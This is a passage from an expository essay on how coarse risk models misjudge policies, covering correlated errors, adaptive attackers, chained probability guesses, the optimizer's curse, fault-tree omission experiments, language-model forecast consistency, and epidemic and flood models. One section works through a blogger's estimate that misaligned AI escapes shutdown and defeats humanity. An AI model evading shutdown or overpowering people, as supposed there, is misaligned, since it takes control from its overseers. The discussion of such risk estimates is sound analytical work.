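independent ones, and however many the analyst collects, they are never worth more than 1/*ρ*. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this for AI models that made rough numerical estimates. The correlation was 0.59, so 30 estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time and the best single model 90%, because models that got a question wrong usually picked the same wrong answer.

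Failures can also set each other off. Lin, Moussawi and colleagues (2017), in *Limits of Risk Predictability in a Cascading Alternating Renewal Process Model*, simulated cities in which a house could catch fire by itself or from a neighbour. When they tried to recover both rates from the simulated records, they tended to overestimate one rate when they underestimated the other. Shifting the two rates in opposite directions by their typical error changed the model's predictions by less than 2%. But a planner choosing between safer wiring, which prevents new fires, and a firebreak, which stops them spreading, needs to know each rate. A model could predict the number of fires correctly and still favour the wrong measure. With a long simulated record the typical errors in the rates were only 3% to 7%, but few real records are that long.

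Ignoring links between failures can make a model underestimate or overestimate risk, depending on how the parts combine. Suppose a policy has ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time, and all of them must succeed. A model that treats the failures as independent gives the policy a 35% chance of working. If the steps tend to fail on the same occasions, the chance could be as high as 90%, so the model makes the policy look worse than it is. Lin and colleagues' statement that most quantitative risk models underestimate catastrophes because they ignore such links is therefore too general.

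### When attackers, residents and bidders adapt

Lucas argued that a new policy changes the behaviour that economic models were fitted to, and the same criticism applies to models of safeguards. Suppose an attacker can break into a computer network with a stolen password, which works 40% of the time, or through a supplier, which works 30% of the time, and so uses passwords. A new login system lowers the success rate of stolen passwords to 4%, and a model that holds the attacker's behaviour fixed predicts a 90% cut in risk. But if the attacker switches to the supplier, which still works 30% of the time, the cut is only 25%. When an attacker always takes the route most likely to succeed, blocking that route cannot lower the success rate by more than the gap between it and the next best route.

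The same omission makes a second safeguard look useless. If the network's owner also lowers the supplier route to 4%, the fixed model shows no benefit, because nobody was using that route. In reality, once the login system is in place, this step cuts the risk from 30% to 4%. Some attackers may give up when the easy route closes, in which case the fixed model understates the first safeguard's benefit too. The fixed model is accurate only for attackers who don't know about the other route or can't use it.

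People may also take more risk behind a safeguard. If a levee cuts the chance of flooding by a fraction *e*, and the value of the property behind it then grows by a fraction *g*, the expected loss is multiplied by (1 − *e*)(1 + *g*). If a levee halves the chance of flooding and the property value then grows by 50%, the expected loss falls by only 25%. The benefit disappears when *g* reaches *e*/(1 − *e*), so a weak safeguard is much easier to cancel than a strong one. The property value would have to double to cancel the benefit of this levee, but would have to reach ten times its original level for a levee that prevents 90% of floods.

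*What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) describes a documented case of road contractors profiting from errors in a forecast. California's transport department estimates how much of each material a project needs, contractors bid a price per unit, and the department usually picks the lowest total. If a contractor thinks the department has underestimated how much of one material it needs, the contractor charges more for that material and less for the others. Suppose the department expects to need 100 units each of concrete and asphalt, but a contractor expects it to need 150 of concrete. If the contractor charges $10 per unit for both, it bids $2,000 and expects to be paid $2,500. If it charges $15 for concrete and $5 for asphalt, it still bids $2,000 but expects to be paid $2,750. The department's quantities might have been a reasonable forecast, but they became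 a less reliable guide to cost once bidders could profit from the errors.

The baseline should also include how people would respond without the policy. If frightened residents would cut their contacts by 30% in an epidemic without any order, and a lockdown brings the total cut to 50%, the lockdown adds only 20 percentage points. A model in which nobody reacts until the government acts would overstate the lockdown's effect as 50 points.

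### Long chains of best guesses

Many risk models multiply a series of factors, and analysts often enter a single best guess for each. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows that this can make the result look more certain than it is. Astronomers estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying factors such as the share of stars with planets and the share of suitable planets where life begins. The answers often imply that there should be many, which makes it puzzling that nobody has detected any.

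"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simplified example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life arising at a star, and each factor could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or an average of 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars. The probability of an empty galaxy is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

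The average number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, but in the second it combines many draws with almost no civilisations and a few with a great many. Single guesses therefore gave the right average but far too much certainty. In the paper's fuller estimate, the average is 27 million civilisations and the median is 0.32. That result depends heavily on the judgement that the rate at which life begins is uncertain by dozens of orders of magnitude. The estimate also treats the factors as independent, although tests of two possible correlations found modest effects.

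A policy can look certain to work for the same reason. Suppose a smuggling ring will send 1,000 consignments of nuclear material across a border, and a new inspection programme will expose the ring if it catches even one. To catch a consignment, officers have to select it, the detector has to register it, and someone has to act on the alarm. The best guess for each step is 20%, so the chance of catching any given consignment is 0.8%. The programme should catch about eight, and the chance that it catches none is 0.03%.

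Now suppose that each 20% could be anything from 0 to 40%. The expected number of catches is still eight, but the chance of catching none rises to about 19%. Sending more consignments does not average out this uncertainty, because the same unknown rates apply to all of them. If the detector hardly ever registers this material, for example, it will miss almost every consignment.

The error can also make a policy look worse than it is. An analyst who multiplies typical values instead of averages gets a result near the median. When the uncertainty is skewed towards high values, the median can be far below the average, as with the median of 0.32 civilisations and the average of 27 million. A policy with a small chance of doing enormous good would then look nearly worthless.

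### The multiple-stage fallacy

A separate dispute is whether people can supply sensible probabilities for a chain of events at all. In 2016 Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, used the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for splitting an event into stages, guessing a probability for each, and multiplying them to get a tiny result. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, or about 2% for all six. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

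Yudkowsky blames three habits. People do not raise their estimates for later stages enough, although a candidate who has passed four stages is evidently stronger than they thought. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme numbers, and someone who never gives a stage more than 95% will give any event split into 20 stages at most a 36% chance.

He also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that each probability had assumed success at the earlier stages, and that no other route to revival seemed nearly as likely. He defended the method in general because it forces people to think through the steps, and because businesses use it with fair success to predict what share of potential customers will buy. He conceded that it is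 hard to imagine properly how several surprises in a row would change one's mind, and that his first version had so many catch-all categories that unspecified problems alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman was right that two examples cannot show whether the method usually helps. But a business has data on every step, so its success with the method is weak evidence that the method works for a chain of guesses about unprecedented events. Despite the name "fallacy", multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, provided the analyst gets the conditions right and counts the other routes to the outcome.

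A later exchange about AI shows how this affects a policy. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers humanity at 2.6%, by multiplying five numbers:

- a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent AI
- a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align it
- a 30% chance that better methods fail too
- a 40% chance that people don't shut it down after near misses
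- an 80% chance that it is then able to defeat humanity

The blogger argued that the stages were properly conditional and that people also make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that calling the numbers conditional does not make them so. He pointed out that vaguely assigning a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of a century implies a 63% chance of extinction. Dividing an outcome into steps and guessing cautiously at each one makes that outcome look less likely. In his example the outcome was survival, so splitting it raised the estimated risk.

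Suppose a new rule raised the chance of a shutdown after near misses from 60% to 80%. This would halve the fourth number, and so halve the whole product whatever the other four numbers were, in this case from 2.6% to 1.3%. But the blogger also gives an 8% chance of catastrophe from deliberate misuse. If the rule does nothing about misuse, the combined risk falls only from about 10.6% to 9.3%, a cut of 12% rather than 50%. Omitting other routes to catastrophe therefore exaggerates the proportional benefit. Guesses that are too low at the other stages understate the absolute benefit. If the two 30% figures should both have been 60%, the rule would remove 5.2 percentage points of risk, four times as much as under the original numbers.

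### Choosing the best-looking policy

A model that is right on average will still overstate the benefit of the policies people choose by using it. Suppose ten policies would each cut a risk by 20%. The model's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The analyst recommends the policy with the highest estimate, which probably has a large error in its favour. The highest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the recommended policy will appear to cut the risk by about 35%. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

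The overstatement grows slowly with the number of options, from 0.56 standard deviations with two to 1.74 with fifteen. It also grows in direct proportion to the model's error, so it is larger for a crude model. It shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one can then win without luck. Smith and Winkler simulated three options and found an overstatement of 0.85 standard deviations when all were equally good, 0.54 when their true values were one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they were three apart. These figures come from their 2007 correction, since the original paper reported 0.22 for the middle case because of a simulation error.

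Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that a policy may be a good choice even when its estimated benefit is too high. If the model is equally unsure about every policy, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet. He adds that the bias also arises when a plan contains many separate choices. Suppose an emergency plan picks the better-looking of two equally good responses in each of 20 scenarios. Its average benefit will be overstated by 0.56 standard deviations, and adding scenarios will not reduce this, because every choice is biased in the same direction.

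The effect could be very large where estimates vary by orders of magnitude. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026) simulated a researcher who ranks 100 threats to humanity by their chance of causing extinction. Most of the threats are tiny, and the researcher's estimates are typically off by a factor of up to 100 in either direction. In the median run, the researcher overestimates the top-ranked threat by a factor of 60,000, so a policy that halved that threat would look 60,000 times more valuable than it was.

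Most of that factor comes directly from the assumed errors. The highest of 100 errors is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and here one standard deviation is a factor of 100, so the largest error alone is a factor of about 100,000. titotal concedes that there are no data on extinctions to check the assumptions against. The simulated researcher also takes every estimate at face value, whereas someone who knew that most threats are tiny would discount a surprisingly high estimate. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

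The estimates for rejected policies err in the opposite direction, making those policies look worse than they are. In the example with ten equal policies, the lowest-ranked one will appear to cut the risk by only about 5%. Nobody finds out that it was as good as the chosen policy, because it is never adopted.

### An omission that all the options share

Independent errors favour some policies over others, but an omission shared by every calculation can raise all the estimates together. Suppose all ten estimates leave out people's reactions, and this inflates each by 10 percentage points. The ranking stays the same, but the winner's apparent effect rises from 35% to 45%. More careful work on each policy will reduce the independent errors, but the extra 10 points will remain as long as that work also leaves out people's reactions. Comparing the policies with each other won't reveal the inflation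 either.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö tried to separate the two biases in real decisions. Across 5,610 Californian highway projects from 2000 to 2014, final costs exceeded the chosen bids by $2.77 billion, or 11%. They estimate that only about 24% of this excess came from bias common to the bids, which leaves about three quarters to selection. In their simulations, an analyst who looked only at the chosen options would have attributed all of the error to the common bias. Anyone who judges a model by the policies that governments adopted could make the same mistake.

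The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, meaning what the analyst would expect of such a policy before modelling it:

adjusted estimate = prior + *w* × (estimate − prior), with *w* = *σ*² / (*σ*² + *τ*²)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the policies' true effects and *τ* is that of the model's errors. Suppose the true effects have a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and the errors again have a standard deviation of 10 points. Then *w* is 25/125, or 0.2. On average, the winner appears to cut the risk by 37%, and shrinking lowers that estimate to 23%, which matches the winner's true average effect.

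With the shared omission added, the winning policy appears to cut the risk by 47%. If the analyst takes the prior from the model's own estimates, which now average 30%, the adjusted figure is 33%, which is 10 points too high. If the prior comes from the record of similar policies, which averages 20%, the adjusted figure is 25%, which is 2 points too high. Shrinking the estimate toward a prior can therefore correct most of a shared error, but only if the prior comes from evidence outside the model.

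Shrinking the estimates can't correct the ranking when the model is equally unsure about every policy, because it moves all the estimates by the same rule. A policy that ranks first only because of the missing detail still ranks first. Shrinking also understates the effect of an exceptional policy. If a policy cuts the risk by 40% and the model estimates this correctly, the shrunken estimate is 24%. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there is no record of similar policies, so the analyst has to use the record from milder events and argue that it applies.

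## Experiments on whether people notice what a risk model leaves out

A coarse model would do less harm if its readers noticed what was missing and allowed for it. Psychologists have tested whether they do, mostly by showing people an incomplete set of causes and asking how much it leaves out.

### A car that will not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed students a fault tree of the reasons a car might not start. The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief. Most listed specific faults, such as lights left on or a broken fan belt. A seventh branch, "all other problems", listed nothing. The students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and divided them among the branches.

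Ninety-three students saw the full tree, 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The instructions warned every group that the main categories probably did not cover everything. A student who allowed for the missing branches should therefore have added those branches' share to "all other problems".

The researchers also tested professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw a pruned one. The results in the table come from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later account by the same team.

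| Share given to "all other problems" | Full tree | Pruned tree, if nobody noticed the gap | Pruned tree, actual answer | Pruned tree, if everyone allowed for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 7.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine branch | 7.8% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

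The "if nobody noticed" figures are the full-tree answers with the missing branches removed and the rest scaled up to 100%. The students in the top row gave almost exactly these figures. They blamed the battery for 43.2% of failures, the same as the scaled figure, while students with the full tree blamed it for 26.4%.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems harsh, because on the same pruned tree the mechanics made about a third of the adjustment needed to allow for everything missing, while the students made about 4% of it. Still, the mechanics failed to allow for most of what was missing, even though they repaired the machine for a living. The groups were small, so the exact fraction means little, and the results were compared with other people's answers to the full tree, not with records of real breakdowns.

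The omission also affects how useful a policy looks. Suppose a motoring club records 1,000 starting failures a year and considers a scheme that would prevent every battery failure. Based on the students' answers, the scheme would prevent 264 failures with the full tree and 432 with the pruned one. In a follow-up study, people who saw pruned trees also judged starting failures of all kinds to be less likely. A lower total could cancel the exaggeration, since 43.2% of 611 failures is also 264. But the club knows the total from its records, so it would take only the percentages from the tree and overestimate the benefit by 64%.

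### Why people overlook the missing causes

Fischhoff and colleagues attributed the result to availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The word "ignition" makes people think of ignition faults, while "all other problems" brings very little to mind.

Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that ambiguous categories could produce the same numbers. A driver whose tree has no ignition branch might remember a corroded cable but count it as a battery problem. The battery's share would then be larger partly because the driver defined the category more broadly. A third possible explanation is that readers reasonably trust whoever drew the tree to have included the causes that matter.

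Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and watched people come up with causes and, separately, sort causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem. Ambiguity added to the problem when the tree's designers could not remove it from the causes or categories. Credibility explained none of the underestimation, although people had clear ideas about what a credible tree looks like. Credibility may still matter in real risk assessments, because a regulator's report on a reactor carries much more authority than a cover story about a car.

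Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that asking people to list missing causes so that they don't overlook them can backfire. People who listed more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who listed fewer, because they found it difficult to list many reasons and took the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. Further experiments found this pattern in people who knew little about the subject. Those who knew more relied on the reasons they recalled, so a long list is more likely to help them. Knowledge reduced the bias but did not remove it, as with the mechanics.

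A general warning seems to help only a little. The original instructions contained one, and the students with pruned trees still failed to notice most of what was missing, though the warning's effect can't be measured without an unwarned group. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the remaining branches had only small effects.

### When more detail raises the estimate

People in the same experiments also erred in the opposite direction. When the researchers split one branch into two, people gave it more total weight, although it covered the same faults.

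Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, made this into a general account of judged probability. People judge descriptions of events, and each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

where *s* is support. The theory's main assumption is that "unpacking" a description into its parts can increase its support but not reduce it. Suppose "an accident at the plant" has a support of 1 and "no accident" has a support of 9, so that the judged risk is 10%. If "a fire, a leak or an explosion at the plant" has a support of 1.5, the judged risk rises to 1.5/10.5, or about 14%. A rule that halves accidents then appears to remove 7 percentage points of risk instead of 5, although nobody has learned anything about the plant.

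Tversky and Koehler's experiments supported the main predictions. Unpacking an event raised its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowered it. The judged probabilities of two complementary events added up to about 100%, but those of three or more mutually exclusive events added up to more, a pattern called subadditivity. The effect was weaker when people judged frequencies ("how many out of 100") than when they judged probabilities. But asking for frequencies does not fully correct for omissions, since the students who saw the pruned trees were already estimating frequencies.

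A higher estimate after unpacking may be closer to the truth, because the longer description can remind someone of a real danger they had forgotten. The pruned tree experiment shows how much people forget. The experiments establish that the two answers are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. There is most reason to think the higher estimate is inflated when the split adds no new causes, or when the estimates for the parts add up to more than 100%.

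Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, offer an explanation in which nobody is reminded of anything. They assume that people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases, and misread some of them at random. If each case has a chance *d* of being misread, an event that makes up a fraction *p* of the cases gets an average estimate of

(1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*

Estimates for two complementary events still add up to 100%. But if an event is split into *n* parts, the estimates for the parts add up to (*n* − 1)*d* more than a single estimate of the whole. This could matter a great deal for rare events. With *d* at only 1%, people would estimate a 0.1% risk at 1.1% as a whole and at 10.1% as the sum of ten equal parts. A policy that halved the risk would then appear to remove 5 percentage points, a hundred times the real figure. This calculation assumes that people judge rare catastrophes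 as they judge events they remember, which is doubtful when they have no such catastrophes to recall.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities drift towards equal shares for whatever categories the analyst lists. They suggest that people start from equal shares and adjust too little. An earlier study by Fox and Rottenstreich produced this effect by changing only the wording of a question. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven. In another of their tasks, people read part of a job applicant's recommendation letter and estimated the applicant's chance of success. The median estimate was 40% with the wording that suggested two possibilities and 23% with the other wording.

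Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of these studies with 603 Americans. They found the effect in most of the judgment tasks, but it was weaker than in the original studies. They found no consistent effect when people chose between bets, so the evidence that categories change decisions is weaker than the evidence that they change estimates. Letting people give a range doesn't seem to remove the effect. In the two studies reported in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, untrained people's upper and lower bounds also depended on the categories.

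### Language models as forecasters

Language models learn from human writing, so they might share these habits. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found human-like patterns, but results from newer tests are more mixed.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked two AI models about 160 short texts, each of which fitted exactly one of three labels. When asked about each label separately, Jev, a model trained to return probabilities, gave answers that added up to 114% on average and exceeded 100% for 159 of the texts, which is the same pattern people show. The results for Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, depended on how the researchers obtained its probabilities. Its answers added up to only 71% when they were calculated from the probabilities of its first word, but averaged close to 100% when Qwen wrote its probabilities as numbers.

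Neither model showed the unpacking effect. Both gave a *lower* probability to "the label is B or C" than to "the label is not A", by 5 percentage points for Jev and 6 for Qwen, although the two statements mean the same thing. But these questions were about classifying text, and the results might differ for forecasts.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 language models to forecast the chance that a share's return would fall in various ranges. They then calculated how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against inconsistencies in the forecasts. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most consistent model to 20 cents for the least. Questions that linked two shares or several days made the forecasts less consistent, even when the researchers kept the number of questions the same.

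A summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the forecasts more consistent, while a news headline about the company made them less consistent, and irrelevant details could increase the inconsistency tenfold. The models also didn't always err in the same direction as people, whose estimates for the parts tend to add up to more than their estimate for the whole. In one especially inconsistent set of answers, a model gave two neighbouring ranges 40% and 38%, which add up to 78%, but gave the combined range 82%. Someone who uses a language model to fill in a detailed risk model therefore can't assume that the extra branches will inflate the total, or correct for it with a standard discount.

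Neither study removed branches from a fault tree, so they bear on how models handle added detail and not on whether they notice omissions.

### From car trouble to catastrophes

Professional risk analysts usually calculate each branch from failure records rather than dividing 100 failures among branches by intuition. This protects them from some of the effects above, but not from omissions. If three branches are missing, the calculation produces the "if nobody noticed" figures in the table. Someone still has to judge how much to allow for the missing branches, and the experiments tested that judgment.

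The mechanics' results are the best evidence on how professionals would do. They did better than the students, but they had seen many cars that would not start. Nobody has comparable experience of nuclear wars or engineered pandemics, so specialists in those fields may be closer to the students' position than to the mechanics'. However, a team that spends a year studying a reactor has checklists, outside reviewers and reports of past incidents to remind it of possible omissions, while the mechanics had only a diagram and a questionnaire.

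Expertise offers limited protection against overconfidence in general. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Their errors probably were not independent, since they all studied the same embankment, so the result is weaker evidence of overconfidence than that figure suggests.

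Vivid detail may also influence people's estimates more when a catastrophe is rare, because they have no familiar rate to keep those estimates down. Slovic and colleagues suggest that just discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Their example is the scientists who publicly raised the hypothetical dangers of recombinant DNA in the 1970s and soon regretted it, as the scarier scenarios got the most publicity. This is an anecdote, and the public may have been right to worry about a technology that nobody yet understood.

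Omitting causes tends to lower the total people estimate and splitting them tends to raise it, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. To measure how much these errors affect its own analysts, an organisation could repeat the 1978 design by giving comparable groups of analysts different versions of the same tree and comparing the policy effects they estimate.

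## Simulation studies that compare coarse and detailed models

Researchers can measure the effect of leaving something out of a risk model by modelling the same system at two levels of detail. In one such study, a simple epidemic model closely matched a detailed one until the researchers simulated a lockdown.

### A lockdown in a simulated epidemic

Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models*, give the published version of the epidemic study mentioned earlier. Their detailed simulation puts one person in each cell of a square grid, and each person is susceptible, infected or recovered. At every step, each infected neighbour has a chance *α* of passing on the disease, so a susceptible person with *m* infected neighbours catches it with probability

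1 − (1 − *α*)ᵐ

If *α* is 20% and two neighbours are infected, the probability of infection is 36%. Infected people recover at some rate, and recovered people gradually lose their immunity. A lockdown sets *α* to zero for about five steps, starting between step 5 and step 10.

The researchers then built three simpler models to imitate the grid. All three track only the total numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people, so they have no record of who lives next to whom. The first uses the standard epidemic equations, which assume that everyone mixes with everyone. The second is a neural network, and the third is a hybrid that passes the output of the equations through a neural network. The researchers fitted each model twice, once to 1,000 epidemics without lockdowns and once to 1,000 with lockdowns, and tested both versions of each model on new epidemics.

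The table gives the average squared gap between the simple model's totals and the grid's, in the paper's units. Each figure is the median of five repeats.

| Simple model | Test without lockdowns: fitted without | Test without lockdowns: fitted with | Test including lockdowns: fitted without | Test including lockdowns: fitted with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard equations | 4.4 | 18.4 | 22.4 | 8.2 |
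| Neural network | 2.9 | 4.1 | 49.4 | 3.5 |
| Hybrid | 2.5 | 3.6 | 18.5 | 3.4 |

An analyst who tested the hybrid only on epidemics without lockdowns would have picked the wrong version. The version fitted only to such epidemics did better on that test, with an error of 2.5 against 3.6. On the test that included lockdowns, its error was more than five times as large as the other version's. Both versions were equally coarse, so the larger error came from how the researchers had fitted the model.

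In the epidemics without lockdowns, Dyer and colleagues varied the infection rate widely from one run to the next but kept it constant within each run. The hybrid was therefore trained on mild and severe epidemics, but never on one in which the infection rate changed partway through. A lockdown changed the rate during a run, so, as in the warhead example, the policy changed something that had always stayed fixed.

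In one example, the grid simulation showed infections falling after a lockdown at step 7. The hybrid trained without any lockdown data predicted that infections would briefly rise and then roughly follow the path they would have taken without a lockdown. The hybrid's equations produce no new infections when the infection rate is zero, so the rise must have come from its neural network, which had not been trained on epidemics like this.

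Errors of this kind can change which policy looks best. In the grid simulation, any lockdown led to fewer infections than no lockdown, so "no lockdown" should rank last. The neural network fitted without lockdowns never ranked it last in five repeats, and ranked it first in one. When the researchers included lockdowns in the fitting, the network and the hybrid ranked it last in all five repeats, but the standard equations did so in only three.

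Training the equations on lockdowns also raised their error on epidemics without lockdowns from 4.4 to 18.4. Dyer and colleagues describe this loss as minor, which is hard to reconcile with the size of the increase. A likely explanation is that the equations assume general mixing, whereas the disease spreads between neighbours on the grid, so no single set of parameter values can reproduce both kinds of epidemic. Better data could therefore not fully correct the equations' errors.

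A second experiment supports the same conclusion more strongly. The detailed simulation followed individual sheep and wolves on a grid of grass, and the policy was to reintroduce bears. All three simple models predicted the effects better when fitted to runs that included the policy, but the difference was only about 25% for the hybrid. The choice of model mattered far more. Even when fitted to runs with bears, the population equations had about 25 times the error of the neural network, although both tracked only totals.

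In both experiments the detailed simulation stood in for reality, so the study measures how well one model matches another. It doesn't measure how well either would predict a real lockdown, since the simulated lockdown stops every infection and everyone obeys it. Someone who wants to use a simple model to choose a policy can still apply the same test, which is to compare the model with detailed runs that include that policy and check whether it ranks the options correctly.

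### Averaging away a flood

Flood models estimate the loss to each building from the depth of the water, the share of the building's value that depth destroys, and what the building is worth. Analysts who lack data on individual buildings use averages for an area. In *Aggregation bias and its drivers in large-scale flood loss estimation*, Pollack, Sue Wing and Nolte (2022) measured how using averages changes the estimates for 1.3 million single-family homes in Massachusetts. In their detailed calculation, they treated each home separately and estimated that 139,836 homes were at risk, with an expected loss of $374 million a year.

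When the researchers replaced each home's value and features with neighbourhood averages, the expected loss fell by 17%. Many of the most expensive homes stand on the coast, where the water gets deepest, and averaging obscures this link between value and depth. Homes in the top tenth for both value and depth made up 0.6% of all homes but accounted for 8.5% of the loss.

When they also averaged the flood depth across each census block, the error reversed. The expected loss rose to 3.7 times the detailed figure, and the number of homes at risk to 4.5 times, because the average spread water over homes that would have stayed dry. When they averaged only over the homes that flooded, the overestimate shrank to 44%. (The paper's abstract gives different figures for the first two errors, 10% too low and 366% too high, but in the same directions.) The errors did not cancel out, even in county totals.

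In an invented example, a policy covers a block of ten homes worth $300,000 each. A flood puts 2 metres of water in one home and leaves the others dry. If that depth destroys half of a home's value, the loss is $150,000. The coarse model averages the water over the block and puts 20 centimetres in every home. If that depth destroys 10% of a home's value, the modelled loss is $30,000 per home, or $300,000 in total, which is twice as much.

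The town expects one such flood and could either raise the exposed home above the water for $100,000 or build a $200,000 barrier to protect the whole block.

| | Loss prevented, detailed model | Loss prevented, coarse model |
|---|---|---|
| Raise one home ($100,000) | $150,000 | $30,000 |
| Build the barrier ($200,000) | $150,000 | $300,000 |

Only raising the home is worth the money in the detailed model, while only the barrier is in the coarse model. The coarse model overstates both the risk and the barrier's benefit, but understates the benefit of raising the home. As with the reactor pumps, correcting the baseline would not fix the comparison, because halving every result would further reduce an estimate for raising the home that is already too low.

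Even so, damage assumptions were a larger source of uncertainty than location in Massachusetts. Pollack and colleagues had little information about the height of each home's ground floor and had to choose among several curves relating depth to damage. Switching between low-damage and high-damage assumptions moved the detailed estimate about ten times as much as averaging either the home values or the flood depths at flooded homes. An agency with money for one improvement might gain more from measuring floor heights than from a finer map.

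### Two flood maps of Los Angeles

The flood depths in the Massachusetts study's detailed model came from the First Street Foundation, which produces flood data for the whole United States. Insurers, house buyers and government agencies use these data to judge the risk to individual properties. In *National-Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management*, Schubert, Mach and Sanders (2024) used the foundation's data as the coarse model for Los Angeles and compared them with a local model that includes levees, culverts, 153,280 street drains and finer terrain data.

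The estimates for Los Angeles County as a whole were fairly close. For a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year, First Street's data gave an estimate of 495,000 people at risk, and the local model without street drains gave 425,000. Adding the drains cut the local estimate by 32%, to about 290,000. Uncertainty about the size of such a flood matters about as much, since the true figure could be 54% below the central estimate or 76% above it.

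The models differed much more on where the water would go. Of all the land that either First Street or the model with drains showed as flooded, only 20% was flooded in both. Across 85 municipalities, their estimates of the number of people at risk typically differed by a factor of seven, and their estimates of the value of property at risk in smaller, more frequent floods typically differed by a factor of about 16.

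The two models also differed on who was at risk. In the local model of the 1% flood, Black residents were strongly overexposed and disadvantaged neighbourhoods were somewhat overexposed. In First Street's data, disadvantaged neighbourhoods were somewhat *under*exposed. Either model might be adequate for setting a county's emergency budget, but a programme to protect the people most at risk could send money to different places depending on which model it used.

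These gaps are not necessarily errors in the national map, because the local model also has weaknesses. Schubert and colleagues did not fit its drains to measurements of real floods. They set the same intake rate for every drain, chosen so that in a flood with a 5% yearly chance, the water would be no deeper than the kerb across about 90% of the flooded area. This roughly matches the county's design standard. They therefore assumed that the drains work about as well as the county intended, although they acknowledge that some areas may not meet the standard. An estimate from this model of how much the existing drains reduce flooding would depend heavily on that assumption.

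The news site Smart Cities Dive reported that the researchers admit they are not sure which model is more accurate. Their case for the local one is that it includes features known to improve predictions of urban flooding. That is a good reason to prefer it for streets and neighbourhoods, but a sevenfold difference between two models does not mean the coarser one is wrong by that much.

Records of actual damage would be a better test. The doctoral thesis *Heterogeneity in flood risk valuation and estimation from county to continental scales* compares the damage models that US agencies mainly use with 846,000 recorded losses from 446 floods, and finds fault with the models. The detailed calculation for Massachusetts also took its damage curves from a US agency, the Army Corps of Engineers. If those curves are wrong, the calculation could be wrong about every home, even though it models each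 one separately.

### What burns in a nuclear war

Adding detail to a model can also move a dispute to the new inputs without settling it. Nuclear winter is the cooling that could follow if burning cities sent enough soot into the stratosphere to block sunlight. The height the soot reaches is crucial because rain soon removes it from the lower atmosphere, but it can stay in the stratosphere for years.

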